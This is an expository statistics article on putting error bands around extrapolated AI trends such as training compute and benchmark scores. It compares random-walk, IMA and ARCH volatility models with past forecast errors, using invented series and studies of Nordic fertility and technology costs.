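# Checking extrapolated AI trends against past forecast errors and volatility bands

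## What are past forecast errors and volatility bands, and why compare them?

Trend extrapolation forecasts a quantity by assuming that it will keep growing at the rate measured in past data. Much quantitative forecasting of artificial intelligence takes this form. Researchers extrapolate training compute (the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model), scores on standard tests, the length of task that a system can complete, and algorithmic efficiency (how much less compute a given level of performance needs because methods have improved). The extrapolated line does not show how far off the forecast might be, so it needs an error band, a range around the forecast with a stated probability of containing the actual value.

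There are two common ways to estimate the range around a forecast. One is to measure how much the series has fluctuated around its trend and use a statistical model to estimate how far such fluctuations could move it by a given date. The other is to collect the errors of earlier forecasts and assume the next error will be of similar size. The two methods are worth comparing because they use different evidence and can give quite different widths.

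### One forecast and its error

This example uses an invented quantity that doubles about once a year. The third column shows its level on a log scale, counted in doublings since the start.

| Year | Value | Doublings since year 0 | Change on the year before |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 0.0 | |
| 1 | 23 | 1.2 | 1.2 |
| 2 | 37 | 1.9 | 0.7 |
| 3 | 80 | 3.0 | 1.1 |
| 4 | 197 | 4.3 | 1.3 |
| 5 | 320 | 5.0 | 0.7 |

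The average change is 1.0 doubling a year. The volatility, which is the standard deviation of the yearly changes, is 0.28 doublings.

At the end of year 5, a forecaster extrapolates three more doublings, from 320 to 2,560 in year 8. Year 5 is the forecast origin, the last date from which the forecaster may use data, and the three years from then to year 8 are the forecast horizon. The observed value in year 8 is 1,280. The ex post forecast error is the observed value minus the forecast value, computed once the target year has passed. In doublings, that is 7 minus 8, or −1.

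An error of one doubling means that the forecast was wrong by a factor of two. Because this series doubles once a year, it is also a year behind the forecast, which had put 1,280 in year 7. (For a series that doubles every four months, the same error would be a delay of four months.) The log scale gives overestimates and underestimates by the same factor errors of the same size. If the value had been 5,120, the raw error would have been 2,560 instead of 1,280, although the forecast would still have been wrong by a factor of two. Some authors use natural logarithms, where one doubling is 0.69, or base ten, where it is 0.30. The sign convention also varies. Chatfield (1998), in *Prediction Intervals*, subtracts the forecast from the observed value, as here, while some demographers do the reverse.

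A volatility band can be calculated by assuming that each yearly change is the average plus a random shock, and that shocks accumulate because nothing pulls the series back after an unusually good or bad year. This model is called a random walk with drift, and Farmer and Lafond (2015) apply it to technology costs in *How predictable is technological progress?* Their error formula allows for the uncertainty in estimating an average and a volatility from only five changes. For the invented series, it gives a 95% band of 1.7 doublings on either side of the year-8 forecast, or about 780 to 8,400 in raw units. The observed 1,280 lies inside this band. As Chatfield points out, a 95% band on the log scale is still a 95% band after conversion to raw units, though it becomes lopsided.

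A band needs a stated probability. *Why population forecasts should be probabilistic* (Keilman, Pham and Hetland, 2002) gives the example of Statistics Norway, which expected between 401,000 and 436,000 children aged 6 to 12 in 2010. School planners could not know whether the chance of landing in that range was 30% or 90%. If a band has a stated probability, we can check it by its coverage, the share of observed values that fall inside. A single hit, as in the invented series, provides almost no evidence. Out of 100 independent forecasts with 95% bands, about five should miss, and if twenty miss, the bands are too narrow.

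### Where past errors come from

The most realistic errors come from published forecasts, because these errors reflect everything that went into the forecast, including the forecaster's judgement about whether the trend would last. The US Federal Reserve relies on errors of this sort. *Gauging the Uncertainty of the Economic Outlook Using Historical Forecasting Errors* (Reifschneider and Tulip, 2017) describes how the Fed's policy committee expresses the uncertainty of its outlook relative to the average errors of private and government forecasters over the previous twenty years.

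Published forecasts can also reveal a bias that a volatility model would miss. Farmer and Lafond note that for several decades, forecasts of the cost of nuclear power in the United States were consistently too low by roughly a factor of three, or about 1.6 doublings. The forecasters were the source of that error. However, it is hard to separate a method's errors from those of the person using it. If a published extrapolation fails, the trend may have changed, or somebody may have skewed the number. The record is also usually short. Keilman and Pham, writing in Lutz and Goldstein's *How to Deal with Uncertainty in Population Forecasting?* (2004), had that problem with Nordic birth rates because few statistical agencies documented their forecasts in enough detail before the 1960s.

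A hindcast, or backtest, is a forecast made today as if from a past origin, using only data up to that origin. Nobody has to have published anything. The invented series yields six hindcasts, if each must have at least two yearly changes behind it and extrapolates the average of all changes so far:

| Origin | Year forecast | Forecast (doublings) | Observed | Error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Year 2 | 3 | 2.85 | 3.0 | +0.15 |
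| Year 2 | 4 | 3.80 | 4.3 | +0.50 |
| Year 2 | 5 | 4.75 | 5.0 | +0.25 |
| Year 3 | 4 | 4.00 | 4.3 | +0.30 |
| Year 3 | 5 | 5.00 | 5.0 | 0.00 |
| Year 4 | 5 | 5.38 | 5.0 | −0.38 |

The six errors come from only six data points, and most of them largely reflect the same jump. Four of the six forecasts run across year 4, when the series jumped by 1.3 doublings, and the forecast from year 4 includes that jump in its growth rate. *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?* (2017) makes the same point about real data, where hindcast errors for a single technology are not independent. Only one of the six errors has a three-year horizon, so the table provides almost no basis for judging the forecast for year 8. Pooling many series helps. Farmer and Lafond obtained 8,212 possible hindcasts from 53 technologies by using every feasible origin and horizon.

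Hindsight is a deeper problem with hindcasts. Even if every calculation stops at the origin, the person doing it knows how things turned out, and that knowledge influences their choice of series and model. Farmer and Lafond began with 66 technologies and kept the 53 whose full record showed a statistically significant fall in cost. Nuclear electricity, whose cost rose, was among the 13 they dropped. This was sensible because they were studying improving technologies, and they report that their basic results were not sensitive to which data they left out. But a forecaster in the middle of one of those records could not have applied the filter. The study of experience curves, which relate a technology's cost to cumulative production, uses hindsight more openly. Its hindcasts treat later production as known in order to isolate the method, but a real forecaster would have had to forecast production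 too. With AI the filter is mostly invisible. For example, someone who hindcasts the growth of training compute today chooses that series already knowing it was worth plotting.

The third source is the naive forecast, which assumes that the latest observed level will persist. From year 5 of the invented series, it gives 320 for year 8, an error of +2 doublings, compared with −1 for the extrapolation. Naive forecasts are a minimum standard because a method that cannot beat them has little to offer. In *Another look at measures of forecast accuracy*, Hyndman therefore proposes expressing forecast errors as multiples of the naive method's average error on the data used for fitting.

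Naive forecasts also supply errors at long horizons for which no published forecasts exist. A naive error over three years is the change in the series over three years. The spread of naive errors at a one-year horizon is therefore the volatility, and the spread at longer horizons shows how quickly fluctuations build up, without any assumption about how shocks behave. For a growing series, one has to subtract the average growth first, or the errors mostly measure the trend. Naive errors cannot show how well anyone would have judged the growth rate. This limitation matters more for a series that everyone expects to keep climbing than for birth rates, which official forecasters often assumed would stay close to their current level.

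### Why a close fit does not make a good band

Past forecast errors are worth checking even when a trend line follows the data closely, because the forecast can still miss by more than the fit suggests. In the invented series, a straight line through the six points on the log scale accounts for 99.4% of the variance. The points typically lie 0.17 doublings from the line, and the usual regression formula turns that into a 95% band for year 8 of 0.8 doublings on either side of a forecast of about 2,800. The band runs from roughly 1,600 to 4,800, and the observed 1,280 falls below it.

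The random walk gave a band more than twice as wide from the same six points. Both models appear to fit the past about equally well, but they differ in what happens after a shock. In the regression, the series returns to its line the year after a bad one, whereas in the random walk the loss is permanent. Six points are too few to show which model is right, and a three-year forecast depends almost entirely on that choice. Farmer and Lafond had the same problem with real series, which were often only 15 or 20 points long and mostly too short for the standard statistical test to work. They chose the random walk largely because it forecast better in hindcasts, especially at short horizons.

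In-sample errors, or residuals, are the distances between the data and the fitted line. Because the line was fitted to those same points, these errors tend to understate how far off its forecasts will be. Out-of-sample errors are measured on data that the fit never used. Chatfield describes how he and Faraway fitted various neural networks to a well-known series of airline data. The one-step-ahead errors on the held-out part typically had about twice the standard deviation of those on the fitted part. The ratio was even larger for the more complicated networks, which fitted the data better but forecast worse. Armstrong (2001), in *Evaluating Forecasting Methods*, advises against choosing a time-series model by its in-sample fit.

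### A range for the growth rate is not a range for the future

The same regression also produces a confidence interval for the growth rate, which people often mistake for the prediction band. The fitted growth rate is 1.01 doublings a year, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.90 to 1.12. That is a doubling time of about 12 months, with an interval from 10.7 to 13.3 months. The confidence interval is a range for the series' underlying growth rate, which is fixed but unknown, while a prediction band is a range for a future value and has to include the shocks still to come.

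A reader who sees only "12 months, 95% interval 10.7 to 13.3" on a chart might draw a fan from the last data point, using the two ends of the interval as doubling times. By year 8 the fan runs from about 2,100 to 3,300. The observed value of 1,280 is far below this range, although it was inside the random-walk band. A chart of AI progress that gives only a doubling time and a range around it leaves the reader in the same position.

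As the record gets longer, the confidence interval shrinks towards zero, but the prediction band keeps a minimum width because even perfect knowledge of the growth rate would not reveal future shocks. The confidence interval also depends on the model. If shocks accumulate, the interval for the growth rate of the invented series widens to between 0.65 and 1.35 doublings a year, or a doubling time of about 9 to 18 months.

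### What each yardstick lacks

*Why time series forecasts prediction intervals aren't as good as we'd hope* (2016), a post on the statistics blog Free Range Stats, lists five sources of forecast error: random individual errors, errors in the estimated parameters, uncertainty about the model's settings (such as how many past values it uses), uncertainty about whether the model was right for the historical data, and uncertainty about whether it will stay right. A confidence interval covers only the parameter errors, while a volatility band also includes the random errors. The other three are harder to put into a formula, and forecasters usually proceed as if the fitted model were true.

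That omission can be large. Chatfield describes Draper's analysis of ten econometric models that used data up to 1980 to forecast the price of oil. Their forecasts for 1990 were often very different, and none of their intervals contained the actual price. Draper attributed only about 20% of the total forecast variance to uncertainty about the future given the chosen model, which is normally the only part analysts count. Since a band's width is proportional to the square root of the variance, a band based on that part alone would be less than half as wide as it should be. Oil is an extreme case, but intervals are commonly too narrow. Free Range Stats' *Forecast Combination* (2016) cites a study in which intervals meant to contain the outcome 95% of the time did so only 71% to 87% of the time.

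Past errors are the obvious remedy because they include whatever went wrong, even if no formula accounts for it. But there are few of them, and they reflect the conditions in which they arose. A band based on twenty calm years of forecasts will be too narrow for a turbulent decade that follows. Past errors can also make the band too wide if, as Keilman and colleagues point out may have happened, errors shrank over successive rounds as forecasting methods improved. Lutz and Goldstein suggest treating past errors as the minimum to allow for if one wants to be on the safe side, but warn that future errors need not replicate them.

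A volatility band can be computed at any horizon, but the model behind it may be false. Past forecast errors don't depend on that model, though they may come from the wrong period or be too few to be reliable. If the two roughly agree, a forecaster has some reason to trust the band's width. Suppose instead that published one-year forecasts of the invented series had errors with a standard deviation of 0.6 doublings, twice the series' volatility. Then either the forecasters added errors of their own, or their forecasts covered more volatile years than the six in the table, or the model leaves something out. The mismatch alone isn't enough to tell which, but it is reason to recheck the band.

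The record of published AI forecasts is thin. In *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a review from the research organization RAND, Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) list the lack of resolved forecasts for calibration among the field's weaknesses. Until more forecasts come due, many of the errors will have to come from hindcasts, and anyone who uses them has to ask how much hindsight influenced the choice of series.

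## How does a fitted volatility model produce an error band?

A forecaster can estimate the size of a series' fluctuations from past data, but also has to assume what happens after a shock. The shock may vanish, persist, keep building for another year or make the next shock larger. Each assumption corresponds to a standard model, and the four models can give very different bands for the same data.

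An illustrative series has eight yearly values, which give seven yearly changes. Its natural logarithm rises by an average of 1.5 a year, or about 4.5-fold growth, and the yearly changes in the logarithm have a volatility of 0.6. Over three years the extrapolated rise is 4.5, so the central forecast is 90-fold growth. In the formulas below, y(t) is the logarithm of the quantity in year t, μ is its underlying growth rate, m is the number of past changes, K is their estimated volatility and h is the forecast horizon in years.

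### A straight line with independent noise

The first model is an ordinary regression on time:

y(t) = a + μt + e(t)

The noise e(t) in one year has no connection with the noise in any other, so a shock affects only a single value. The forecast can still miss because of noise in the target year, an error in the height of the fitted line, or an error in its slope. If the noise has a standard deviation of s and there are n data points, the forecast error has a standard deviation of

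s × √(1 + 1/n + d²/D)

where d is the distance in years from the midpoint of the record to the target date, and D is the sum of the squared distances of the data points from that midpoint. Only the last term grows with the horizon. For eight yearly points D is 42, and a target three years past the end lies 6.5 years from the midpoint. The three terms are then 1, 0.125 and 1.006, so the slope error contributes about as much as the noise in the target year.

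Each yearly change contains the noise of two years, so the volatility of yearly changes, K, is √2 times the noise around the line, s. A K of 0.6 corresponds to an s of 0.42, and the forecast error has a standard deviation of 0.62. Since s is only an estimate, the band uses Student's t distribution, which has fatter tails than the normal distribution, especially with few degrees of freedom. Eight points minus two fitted parameters leaves six degrees of freedom, so an 80% band extends 1.44 standard deviations either way and a 95% band 2.45. In raw units, the 80% band is a factor of 2.4 either way and the 95% band a factor of 4.6.

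### The random walk with drift

In the second model, each year starts from wherever the previous one ended:

y(t) = y(t−1) + μ + n(t)

The shock n(t) never fades. The forecaster takes the latest value and adds h times the estimated growth rate. Farmer and Lafond split the resulting error into two parts:

error = h × (true growth rate − estimated growth rate) + sum of the h future shocks

The estimated growth rate is the average of m past changes, each with variance K², so its own variance is K²/m. Multiplying the error by h multiplies the variance by h², which gives K²h²/m for the first part. The second part adds up h independent shocks and has variance K²h. One part depends only on past shocks and the other only on future shocks, so the two variances add. The square root of their sum is the scale of the band:

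K × √(h + h²/m)

*How well do experience curves predict technological progress?* credits this result to Sampson (1991) and to Clements and Hendry (2001). Sampson used the true volatility, which forecasters don't know, so Farmer and Lafond divide the error by the scale calculated from the estimated K. This ratio follows Student's t distribution with m − 1 degrees of freedom.

For the illustrative series, h + h²/m is 3 + 9/7, or 4.29. Its square root is 2.07, and multiplying by 0.6 gives a scale of 1.24. With six degrees of freedom, the 80% band is ±1.79 on the log scale, a factor of 6 in either direction. The 95% band is ±3.04, a factor of 21. Around a central forecast of 90-fold growth, the 80% band runs from about 15-fold to 540-fold and the 95% band from about 4-fold to 1,900-fold. The 95% band therefore covers between one and five years' worth of trend growth over the next three years.

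Future shocks account for 70% of the variance at this horizon and the uncertain growth rate for 30%. The shares are equal when the horizon is as long as the record, here seven years. The band widens roughly with the square root of time at short horizons. At long horizons it widens almost in proportion to time, because a wrong growth rate adds the same error every year.

Leaving out the estimation errors makes the band much too narrow when there are so few data. Treating the growth rate as known would cut the 95% factor from 21 to 13, and treating the volatility as known too would cut it to less than 8. *Predictive Intervals for Age-Specific Fertility* (Keilman and Pham, 1998) reports that, in a more elaborate model of Norwegian birth rates, methods that ignored errors in the estimated coefficients also understated the uncertainty.

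The average of the yearly changes is the last value minus the first, divided by m, because the intermediate values cancel. This makes the random walk forecast sensitive to unusual end points. If the last observation of the illustrative series were 0.6 higher, the three-year forecast would rise by 0.86, or a factor of 2.4, since the higher value raises both the starting point and the growth rate. A regression forecast would rise by only 0.4, or a factor of 1.5.

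The central forecast is a median. Farmer and Lafond chose it partly because, unlike the mean, it doesn't require an estimate of the volatility. The mean lies above the median because the band is lopsided in raw units. If the scale of 1.24 were exactly right, the mean would be about 195-fold growth, more than twice the median of 90. When a report labels its central line the "expected" value, the line could be either the median or the mean.

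A volatility of 0.6 seems, if anything, low for something that grows this fast. Among the technologies that Farmer and Lafond studied, those that improved faster tended to be more volatile. Their straight-line fit to that relationship would imply a volatility of about 1.2 at a growth rate of 1.5, while their curved fit would imply about 0.7. Both figures are extrapolations, because the fastest-improving technology in the data, DNA sequencing, improved by only 0.84 a year, with a volatility of 0.83.

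### What goes wrong if the line is the wrong model

Suppose a random walk with a volatility of 0.6 produced the eight values, but the forecaster fits a straight line. The residuals would typically have a standard deviation of about 0.49, against 0.42 if the noise were independent. Eight points are too few to distinguish the two cases. The regression formula would give a standard deviation of about 0.72 for the three-year forecast error, but the actual figure would be about 1.37. The stated band would be roughly half as wide as it should be on the log scale.

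The opposite mistake is to use a random walk when the series returns to its line, which makes the 80% factor of 6 much larger than necessary. Which mistake matters more depends on the decision. If shocks accumulate, a regression band would badly mislead someone who needs to be ready for fast growth. Someone testing whether a new data point breaks the trend would rarely find a break with a random-walk band.

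### When one year's shock carries into the next

The random walk still treats each year's change as independent of the last. In practice, a good year might be followed by another good year, for example if a new method takes time to spread. Farmer and Lafond allow for this with an integrated moving average model, or IMA(1,1):

y(t) = y(t−1) + μ + n(t) + θ × n(t−1)

The parameter θ is the fraction of this year's shock that the model adds again next year. If θ is 0.63, a shock of 1.0 raises the series by 1.0 at once and by another 0.63 a year later, and the total increase of 1.63 is permanent. If θ is zero, the model is the ordinary random walk.

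Correlated changes can also be an artefact of annual averaging, which many of Farmer and Lafond's series use. Averaging spreads the effect of an autumn shock across two yearly changes. For a random walk, this alone gives a correlation of about 0.25 between one change and the next, equivalent to a θ of about 0.27. A series of year-end records would avoid the problem.

For a forecaster who still extrapolates the simple average growth rate, the scale of the band becomes

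K × √(A / (1 + θ²)), where A = −2θ + (1 + 2(m−1)θ/m + θ²) × (h + h²/m)

Here K is still the volatility of the yearly changes. The formula looks complicated because shocks have different weights. A shock in any forecast year before the last has a weight of 1 + θ, a shock in the target year has a weight of 1, and the last shock before the forecast origin still adds θ times its size in the first forecast year. In the illustrative example, a θ of 0.63 raises the scale from 1.24 to 1.55, which widens the 80% band to a factor of about 9 either way and the 95% band to a factor of about 45.

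The table compares the three models at different horizons, all with a volatility of 0.6 and seven past changes. Each entry is the factor by which the band extends above and below the central forecast.

| Model | 80%, 1 year | 80%, 3 years | 80%, 5 years | 95%, 3 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Straight line | 2.2 | 2.4 | 2.8 | 4.6 |
| Random walk with drift | 2.5 | 6.0 | 12.5 | 21 |
| IMA(1,1), θ = 0.63 | 2.5 | 9.4 | 26 | 45 |

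The models' 80% factors range from 2.8 to 26 at five years but hardly differ at one year, so a few one-year forecast errors would do little to show which model is right.

The figures in the last row are rough. The formula assumes that the forecast error and the estimated volatility are independent, which isn't quite true when changes are correlated. Farmer and Lafond found by simulation that it works reasonably well with more than 15 past changes and very well with more than 30. Positively correlated changes move together, so a sample of only seven tends to stay close to its own average and understate the volatility. With θ at 0.63, the estimated variance would be about 13% too low on average, which by itself would make the formula's band too narrow.

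A single short series also can't provide a usable value of θ. Farmer and Lafond's estimates for individual technologies ranged from −1 to 1, so they used one value for all of them. They chose 0.63 because it matched the size of their hindcast errors, although a weighted average of the individual estimates was only 0.25. Using 0.63 for an AI series therefore means using past forecast errors from other technologies to set the band's width. The resulting band may well be better, but it is no longer independent of those errors.

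### When shocks change the volatility itself

So far K has been constant. ARCH models, short for autoregressive conditional heteroscedasticity, let it vary. Engle introduced them in 1982, in a study of inflation in the United Kingdom. The simplest version, ARCH(1), can be attached to a random walk. Each shock n(t) is drawn from a distribution with variance V(t), and that variance depends on the previous shock:

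V(t) = ω + α × n(t−1)²

The constants ω and α cannot be negative, because a variance can't be. A large shock in either direction makes the next one likely to be large too. In a random walk, the shock permanently changes the level of the series, but its effect on volatility fades.

Bollerslev's generalized version of 1986, GARCH, adds the previous variance:

V(t) = ω + α × n(t−1)² + β × V(t−1)

Turbulence can then last a long time even if α is small. *Sector Volatility Prediction Performance Using GARCH Models and Artificial Neural Networks* (2021) notes that a GARCH model with one term of each kind is equivalent to an ARCH model with infinitely many past shocks. If α + β is below 1, the expected variance moves back toward a long-run level of ω/(1 − α − β), and the gap is multiplied by α + β each period.

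The width of the band now depends on recent shocks. Suppose that the illustrative series has a long-run volatility of 0.6, that α is 0.4 and β is zero, and that the latest shock was 1.2, twice the usual size. Volatility is then 0.89 next year, followed by 0.73 and 0.66. Over three years the accumulated shocks have a standard deviation of 1.32, compared with 1.04 if volatility were constant and 0.92 if the latest shock had been zero. The difference is largest at short horizons. A year ahead, the standard deviation is 0.89 after the large shock and 0.46 after a year with no shock, but further out both bands widen at nearly the same rate.

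These figures leave out estimation error. ARCH models have no simple formula that includes it, so forecasters simulate. They draw parameter values from their estimated distribution, generate a random path of shocks, repeat this thousands of times, and take the band from the simulated outcomes. Keilman and Pham's birth-rate forecasts in Lutz and Goldstein, for example, used 5,000 runs.

### Why ARCH needs more data than AI series have

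Estimating α takes more data than estimating a growth rate, which needs only two points that are far enough apart. The forecaster has to see whether large shocks tend to follow large shocks, and that requires a fair number of large shocks. Seven yearly changes provide six consecutive pairs. In an ARCH(1) model, α equals the correlation between one squared shock and the next. An estimate from six pairs would have a standard error of roughly 0.4, so the forecaster could not distinguish a true α of 0.4 from zero.

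Hwang and Valls Pereira (2006), in *Small sample properties of GARCH estimates and persistence*, recommend at least 250 observations for ARCH(1) and 500 for GARCH(1,1). With fewer, their GARCH estimates were biased downwards, and the fitting procedure often failed to find a solution with non-negative parameters. Collecting 250 observations takes about a year for daily stock returns, almost 21 years for a monthly series, and 250 years for an annual one. Some researchers use fewer. Keilman and Pham had 101 annual birth rates, which is still far more data than any annual AI series can offer.

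Measuring more often would not solve the problem for AI, because nearly all the daily changes in a record that moves a few times a year would be zero. A GARCH model fitted to them would mostly describe the timing of releases.

A limited search of preprints found no study that fits an ARCH-type model to training compute, benchmark scores, task time horizons or algorithmic efficiency. The closest match, *Examining the Relationship between Scientific Publishing Activity and Hype-Driven Financial Bubbles* (2025), models share-price volatility by fitting GARCH to monthly stock-market returns, with features of scientific collaboration networks from a year earlier as predictors. For AI trends, the practical choice is among the three models with constant volatility.

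### Uneven release dates

The formulas so far assume one observation a year, but AI developers don't release models at regular intervals. Li, Lee and Tuljapurkar (2004), in Lutz and Goldstein's volume, faced the same problem when forecasting mortality in China, where national death rates by age existed only for 1974, 1981 and 1990. They summarized the rates in a single index and modeled it as a random walk with drift in calendar time. A change over nine years then includes nine yearly shocks, so it has a larger variance than a change over a shorter gap.

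The growth rate is still the last value minus the first, divided by the whole span S in years. The volatility is the square root of

K² = sum of (change − gap × growth rate)² / (S − sum of gap² / S)

With yearly data, this reduces to the usual formula for a variance.

An invented example shows why the release dates matter. Three record-setting models appear at months 0, 6 and 24, each two doublings above the one before. Volatility is zero if progress is measured per release, because every step is the same size. But growth over time averages two doublings a year, which implies one doubling in the first six months and three in the next eighteen. The series is therefore one doubling ahead of schedule at month 6 and back on schedule by month 24, and the formula gives a volatility of 1.6 doublings a year.

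Li, Lee and Tuljapurkar point out that the precision of the growth rate depends on the length of the span, not on the number of observations. Extra models in the middle of the record therefore don't make the growth rate more precise, but they do improve the estimate of volatility, which three points can hardly determine. Three points leave only one independent deviation from the average, so the t distribution has a single degree of freedom. For the three invented models, the 80% band a year after the last release is a factor of about 70 either way, and the 95% band is a factor of more than 40 million. These bands are too wide to publish, but three points can't justify narrower ones without other information.

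When a country has death rates for only two dates, Li, Lee and Tuljapurkar suggest borrowing the variance from a similar country. An AI forecaster could likewise borrow a volatility from a longer series, if there is some reason to think the two series fluctuate alike. They also emphasize that three points are enough only if one assumes a random walk, because three points are too few to test that assumption.

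### Records that cannot fall

A random walk can fall, but a frontier series cannot because it consists of record values. For the illustrative series, the lower end of the 95% band one year ahead is slightly below the current record, and at three months even the 80% band extends below it. The simplest fix is to cut the band off at the current record and treat the probability below it as the chance that nothing better appears. Strong growth makes this unnecessary at longer horizons. A percentage score also has a ceiling, so its band needs a transformation that keeps it within bounds. In 1994, Lee and Tuljapurkar used a generalized logit to keep forecasts of American birth rates between 0 and 4 children per woman.

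A data set that lists only record-setting models ends on a success. Using that last record as the forecast origin biases the trend upwards, because it leaves out the months since then without a new record. Suppose that nothing beats the third invented model for nine months. The growth rate is two doublings a year when measured to that model's release date, but 1.45 when measured to the present.

Keeping only records also hides bad luck, because a model that falls short of the record doesn't enter the series and the frontier looks flat. The record can therefore fluctuate less than the models behind it. Its increases also come in jumps, unlike normally distributed shocks. Farmer and Lafond simulated random walks with fatter-tailed shocks and found that this increased forecast errors mostly at short horizons, so the shape of the shocks matters more for a forecast of next year's record than for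 one five years out. However, their simulated shocks could be negative, unlike changes in a record.

### Measurement error

Many AI quantities are estimates. A published compute figure may be a reconstruction, and a benchmark score depends on which questions are in the test. If one value is too high by chance, the change before it is too large and the change after it is too small. Measurement error therefore adds to the measured volatility and makes successive changes negatively correlated. If the errors are independent with standard deviation s, they add 2s² to the variance of the changes and subtract s² from the covariance between successive changes.

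A random-walk band treats measurement error as real movement that accumulates. If measurement error accounts for half of the variance of the changes in the illustrative series, the band is still about right one year ahead, because the old and new measurements both contain errors. But the 80% factor should be about 4.4 instead of 6 at three years, and about 7 instead of 12.5 at five years. The problem is worse when the series tracks record scores, because a lucky score is more likely to set a record. The frontier is then too high, and the next real advance may not set a new record.

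A forecaster who knows the size of the measurement error can give less weight to noisier data. Keilman and Pham did this for years in which they had estimated the parameters of the birth-rate curve less precisely. The same would work for AI scores published with standard errors.

Measurement error also connects the first three models. A random walk observed with error is an IMA(1,1) model with a negative θ. In the example where half of the variance is error, θ is about −0.27. If all of it is error, θ is −1 and the series is a straight line with independent noise. Choosing between the models therefore depends on the correlation between one change and the next. That correlation is −0.25 for the noisy random walk and +0.45 for a θ of 0.63, which correspond to three-year 80% factors of 4.4 and about 9. An estimate from seven changes would have a standard error of about 0.4, too large to separate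 the two reliably.

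## What did the comparison show for birth rates and technology costs?

*Time Series Based Errors and Empirical Errors in Fertility Forecasts* (Keilman and Pham, 2004) compared volatility bands for birth rates with the past errors of official forecasters. The bands were about right in two countries and much too narrow in two others. Farmer and Lafond made a similar comparison for technology costs, using errors from hindcasts. Their simplest model predicted squared errors only half as large as the real ones. The causes of these mismatches are harder to establish.

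### A century of Nordic birth rates

The total fertility rate is the number of children a woman would have if she lived through her childbearing years at the birth rates of a single year. Keilman and Pham's article, which appears in Lutz and Goldstein, covers this rate in Norway, Denmark, Sweden and Finland from 1900 to 2000. The rate became much steadier over the century. The standard deviation of its yearly changes fell from 0.29 children in the first half to 0.07 in the second in Finland, and from 0.14 to 0.065 in Norway. A model with constant volatility would not suit this record, so Keilman and Pham used an ARCH model, in which volatility changes over time.

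In their model, the logarithm of the rate drifts slowly back towards a long-run level. Each year, its distance from that level is 96% to 98% of the previous year's distance, plus a new disturbance. Separate terms account for the two world wars and the 1918 influenza, and the 5,000 simulated futures include a small chance of another such catastrophe.

The ARCH estimates were unreliable even with 101 observations. The parameter that links one year's variance to the previous year's shock was 0.71 for Finland, 0.36 for Norway, 0.27 for Denmark and zero for Sweden. But a longer report on 18 countries published the same year, *Empirical errors and predicted errors in fertility, mortality and migration forecasts* (Keilman and Pham, 2004), gives 0.005 for Denmark over the same century.

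The slow return to the long-run level matters more for distant forecasts, because it keeps the band from widening indefinitely. For Norway, the estimated share of the distance from that level remaining after a year was 0.975, with a standard error of 0.020. The data therefore can't distinguish the share from 1, which would mean no return at all. With the estimated share, Norway's 95% band for 2050 ran from 0.77 to 2.96 children. Changing only the share, to exactly 1, gave a band from 0.85 to 4.23. The simulations also discarded any draw of the share that was 1 or more. A century of data was too little to show whether shocks fade, so the forecasters had to choose, as with the six points in the invented series.

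The width of the bands also depended on the base period. When Keilman and Pham refitted the models to 1945–2000, the 95% band narrowed by 1.4 children for Norway and widened by 1.2 for Sweden. The original bands for 2050 were only a little over two children wide.

### Five and ten years ahead

To measure past errors, Keilman and Pham compared official birth rate forecasts with actual birth rates up to 2000. They used forecasts made since 1969 in Norway, 1972 in Sweden and Finland, and 1974 in Denmark. Most forecasts came in two or three variants, and the agencies rarely said which one they thought most likely, so Keilman and Pham included all of them.

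If errors are normally distributed, about two-thirds of them lie within one standard deviation of their average, so a 67% band is roughly two standard deviations wide. The table compares these widths with those from the ARCH models, in children per woman.

| Country | Model, 5 years | Past errors, 5 years | Model, 10 years | Past errors, 10 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Norway | 0.30 | 0.62 | 0.49 | 0.83 |
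| Denmark | 0.34 | 0.38 | 0.52 | 0.49 |
| Sweden | 0.35 | 0.61 | 0.55 | 0.67 |
| Finland | 0.30 | 0.35 | 0.47 | 0.40 |

At five years, the two methods roughly agree for Denmark and Finland, but the band from past errors is twice as wide as the model's for Norway and 1.8 times as wide for Sweden. Small samples don't seem to explain the difference, because even after allowing for sampling error, the band from past errors would be at least 0.48 wide for Norway and 0.47 for Sweden, well above the model's figures. However, that calculation understates the uncertainty because it treats the variants of a single forecast as separate observations, although the same people made them at the same time from the same data.

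Keilman and Pham think fertility was probably harder to forecast in Norway and Sweden than in Denmark and Finland, mainly because Norwegian fertility fell steeply in the early 1970s and Swedish fertility fluctuated strongly around 1990.

They also suggest that the errors may not follow a normal distribution. Across 14 countries in their European report, the sizes of the errors were close to an exponential distribution, which has more very small and very large errors than a normal distribution with the same spread. If that shape holds for Norway and Sweden, and errors in both directions are equally likely, a 67% band is about 1.6 standard deviations wide. The five-year bands from past errors then shrink to 0.48 in both countries, which is still 1.6 times the model's width for Norway and 1.4 times for Sweden. The shape of the distribution could therefore account for up to half of the gap.

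Another possibility is that the forecasters added errors of their own. Keilman and Pham also computed naive errors, the errors from assuming no change, and at five years the bands from these were very close to the model's. So the official forecasters in Norway and Sweden had larger errors than someone who had assumed no change throughout the century. But they worked only in the last three decades, which included the Norwegian fall and the Swedish swings, so their larger errors could reflect a difficult period rather than poor forecasting. Naive errors for those same decades would help to separate the two explanations, but the published comparison pools the whole century.

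### Fifty years ahead

The official records are too short to check distant horizons, so only the naive errors can be used there. Keilman and Pham conclude that these errors agree well with the model, and that both imply a 67% band roughly 0.75 to 0.85 children wide after fifty years. Their table of simulated forecasts in Lutz and Goldstein has wider bands, of 1.01 children for Norway and Finland and 1.12 for Sweden. The naive errors had a standard deviation of around 0.4, which gives a band of about 0.8, so the model's bands in the table are about 25% to 40% wider. That agreement is still tolerable for such a long horizon, but it is not as close as the article's text suggests.

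The comparison is also weaker evidence than it looks, because the model and the naive errors come from largely the same birth rates. Each country has about a hundred fifty-year naive errors, but nearly all overlap, since 1850 to 2000 contains only three separate fifty-year spans. Fertility was in one long decline for most of that time.

Keilman and Pham's main conclusion is that past errors give no reason to think the model's bands are too wide. Their evidence answers the objection of many demographers that a 95% band running from below one child per woman to almost three looks absurd. But the five-year errors for Norway and Sweden suggest that the band is too narrow, which they discuss less. The models and the error records both stop in 2000, so the comparison can't show how well the bands did afterwards.

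### When everyone errs in the same direction

The European report has a larger collection of past errors, from official forecasts made in 14 countries since 1950. Ten years ahead, about one forecast in ten missed the fertility rate by more than 0.64 children per woman. The report's 95% bands at that horizon extend at most about 0.6 either way, and in some countries only half as far. Pooled past errors would have fallen outside even the widest of these bands about twice as often as the intended 5%. This comparison is rough, because the bands start from 2000, when fertility was stable, while the errors include the fertility collapse of the late 1960s and 1970s.

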